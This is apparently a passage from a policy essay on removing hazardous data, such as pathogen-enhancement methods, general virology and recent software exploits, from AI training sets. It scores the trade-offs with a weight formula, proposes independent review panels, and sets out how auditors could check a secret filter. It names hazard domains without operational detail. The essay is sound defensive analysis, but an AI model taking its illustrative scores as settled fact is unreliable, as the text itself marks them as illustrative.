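A developer that proposed to remove all of virology would have trouble at the second step. Basic knowledge of how viruses reproduce could help an attacker, but so could knowledge of chemistry or the ability to read. The developer would have to identify a more specific route to harm, which would probably narrow the proposal to something like the previous case.

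The purposes, however, are many and easy to name. Doctors ask about hepatitis, farmers about disease in their animals, and students about their coursework. Removing virology from the training data would make a model worse at all of these, and no safer body of text could replace it, because any safe text on the subject would also be virology and would be removed too.

To measure the loss, a developer would need new questions from working virologists, because existing virology questions overlap with those on biothreats. The virologists would have to separate ordinary knowledge from hazardous knowledge. They should do this before anyone trains a model, since it is easy to decide afterwards that a question the filtered model failed must have been hazardous.

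### Exploit development

Exploits are programs or techniques that take advantage of a software flaw. Attackers use them to break in, and defenders use them to prove that a flaw is serious and to test repairs. They are clearly hazardous, but it is much less certain that removing data reduces the hazard, since Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its new hacking ability after Moonshot removed security data.

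A developer can still consider a narrower body of data, such as working exploits with explanations. An exploit is very dangerous while most organizations have not yet repaired the flaw, but it has mainly educational value once nobody runs the software. The developer could therefore train on old exploits and repaired code, and hold back recent exploits until a set period after the repair is released. It would then compare how well models trained with and without the recent exploits can find and fix flaws.

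This rule would also have to cover reinforcement learning, where a model can practise breaking into programs without reading any exploit. The developer would treat a set of practice tasks as a body of data and apply the same steps to it.

### Scoring the balance

Alexy's weight formula can set out the final comparison. The top line is the loss to legitimate users if the developer removes the data, and the bottom line is the harm that removal would prevent. Harm that would happen anyway doesn't count, so a weak filter gets no credit for the whole danger. The harm is lower for closed weights because classifiers and monitoring already prevent part of it. All the scores below are illustrative, and the two sides have equal abstract weight:

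| Data | Weights | Loss to users × evidence | Harm prevented × evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods for enhancing pathogens | Closed | Light, plausible: 1 × ½ | Moderate, plausible: 2 × ½ | ½: removal stands |
| Methods for enhancing pathogens | Open | Light, plausible: 1 × ½ | Serious, plausible: 4 × ½ | ¼: removal stands |
| General virology | Closed | Serious, certain: 4 × 1 | Moderate, plausible: 2 × ½ | 4: removal fails |
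| General virology | Open | Serious, certain: 4 × 1 | Serious, plausible: 4 × ½ | 2: removal fails |
| Recent exploits | Closed | Moderate, plausible: 2 × ½ | Light, plausible: 1 × ½ | 2: removal fails |
| Recent exploits | Open | Moderate, plausible: 2 × ½ | Moderate, plausible: 2 × ½ | 1: a tie |

Changing any score by one grade doubles or halves the result. The decisions to remove pathogen methods from an open-weight model and to keep virology in a closed one would stand after any single change of this size, but one change could turn a result of ½ or 2 into a tie. For instance, if vaccine researchers showed that removing the pathogen methods would be a moderate loss, the case for removing them from a closed model would become a tie. Reviewers should spend most of their time on scores that could change the decision.

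The arguments for and against removing exploits from an open-weight model's training data are tied, so the outcome depends on the default rule. The usual rule upholds a measure when there is a tie, so the developer could remove the exploits. The result would be the same under a rule that required developers planning to publish their weights to justify including hazardous data. Moonshot's decision to remove security data therefore looks only narrowly defensible.

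Open weights favour removal in all three cases, but they would reverse the answer for virology only if someone showed that the field as a whole adds a serious danger and that researchers would lose much less than they expect.

### Who should review the decision?

The team that trains a model should not decide alone what the model needs, since the team gains from a more capable model. A security team has the opposite bias, because people will blame it for an attack but probably not for a delayed vaccine. The developer could ask virologists to score the loss and biosecurity specialists to score the harm, with neither group seeing the other's scores until it has finished its own. A statistician who belongs to neither group should check the experiments.

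The American reviews of dangerous research used vague definitions, and their recommendations did not bind the funding agencies. A developer's panel should therefore work from written definitions and have the power to stop a training run or a release. It should also have a deadline, so that delay over a difficult case doesn't become a ban by default.

An internal panel may be enough for a closed model if outsiders periodically inspect the panel's work, because the developer can correct a mistake in its next model or its access rules. For an open-weight model, an outside body should agree to the decisions about the most hazardous data before the developer releases the weights. The independent board that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data could do this for biology, since it would already employ the right specialists. Scientists who believe a filter has damaged their field should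 be able to appeal to the same body.

The panel's record should include the purposes, the route to harm, the substitutes it considered and any disagreement over the scores. It should also show that the developer chose the tolerance before seeing the results. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, for example, fixed its tolerances and hypotheses in a written file before any accuracy figures were read. The panel should reopen a case when someone proposes a better substitute or when the developer builds a much larger model, since a small model's results may no longer apply.

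### Auditing a filter that has to stay secret

A developer can disclose much about a filter while keeping its criteria secret to avoid guiding attackers. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code, a random sample of 100 terms from their word list, and examples of the documents they removed. They withheld the full set of removed documents as a precaution.

Even those few examples show useful patterns. The filter had removed a programming forum question about how to protect a company's software from copying, and a set of French translation exercises that mentioned drought monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the translations confused the classifier, which they had trained only on English. An auditor should therefore ask for error rates by source and language, which a developer can publish without revealing any hazardous titles.

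To go further, the auditor needs access to the filter itself, in a secure room or on the developer's computers. The auditor can then check for overreach fairly easily by reading a random sample of removed documents and counting the harmless ones, with special attention to neighbouring sciences. The sample would also show whether the filter was removing political criticism or material about a competitor's products in the name of safety.

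It is much harder to check for hazardous documents that the filter missed. In the invented collection, the first filter leaves 50,000 hazardous documents among about 949 million, or one in 19,000. An auditor who read 1,000 of the remaining documents would find nothing hazardous about 95 percent of the time. But the auditor would also find nothing 37 percent of the time if the developer had not filtered the collection at all:

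$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

A clean random sample therefore provides almost no evidence. The auditor should instead run known hazardous documents through the filter and count how many it catches. If it catches 380 out of 400, its true catch rate is probably between 93 and 97 percent. The test documents have to resemble real training text, because Chen and colleagues' experience suggests that a filter can do well on artificial examples but worse on the real collection. The auditor can also read documents that scored just below the filter's threshold, where mistakes are most likely.

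The developer might still show the auditor one filter and use another. To prevent this, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the filter before training begins. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The auditor could use it to confirm that the filter was the original one, without the criteria being made public. The auditor would then run that filter on a random part of the raw collection and compare the result with the data the developer used.

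Finally, the auditor should test the trained model with two sets of questions that the developer has not seen, one on the hazard and one from scientists in neighbouring fields. A filter can pass every check on documents and still leave a model that can answer too many questions about the hazard or too few about the science around it.
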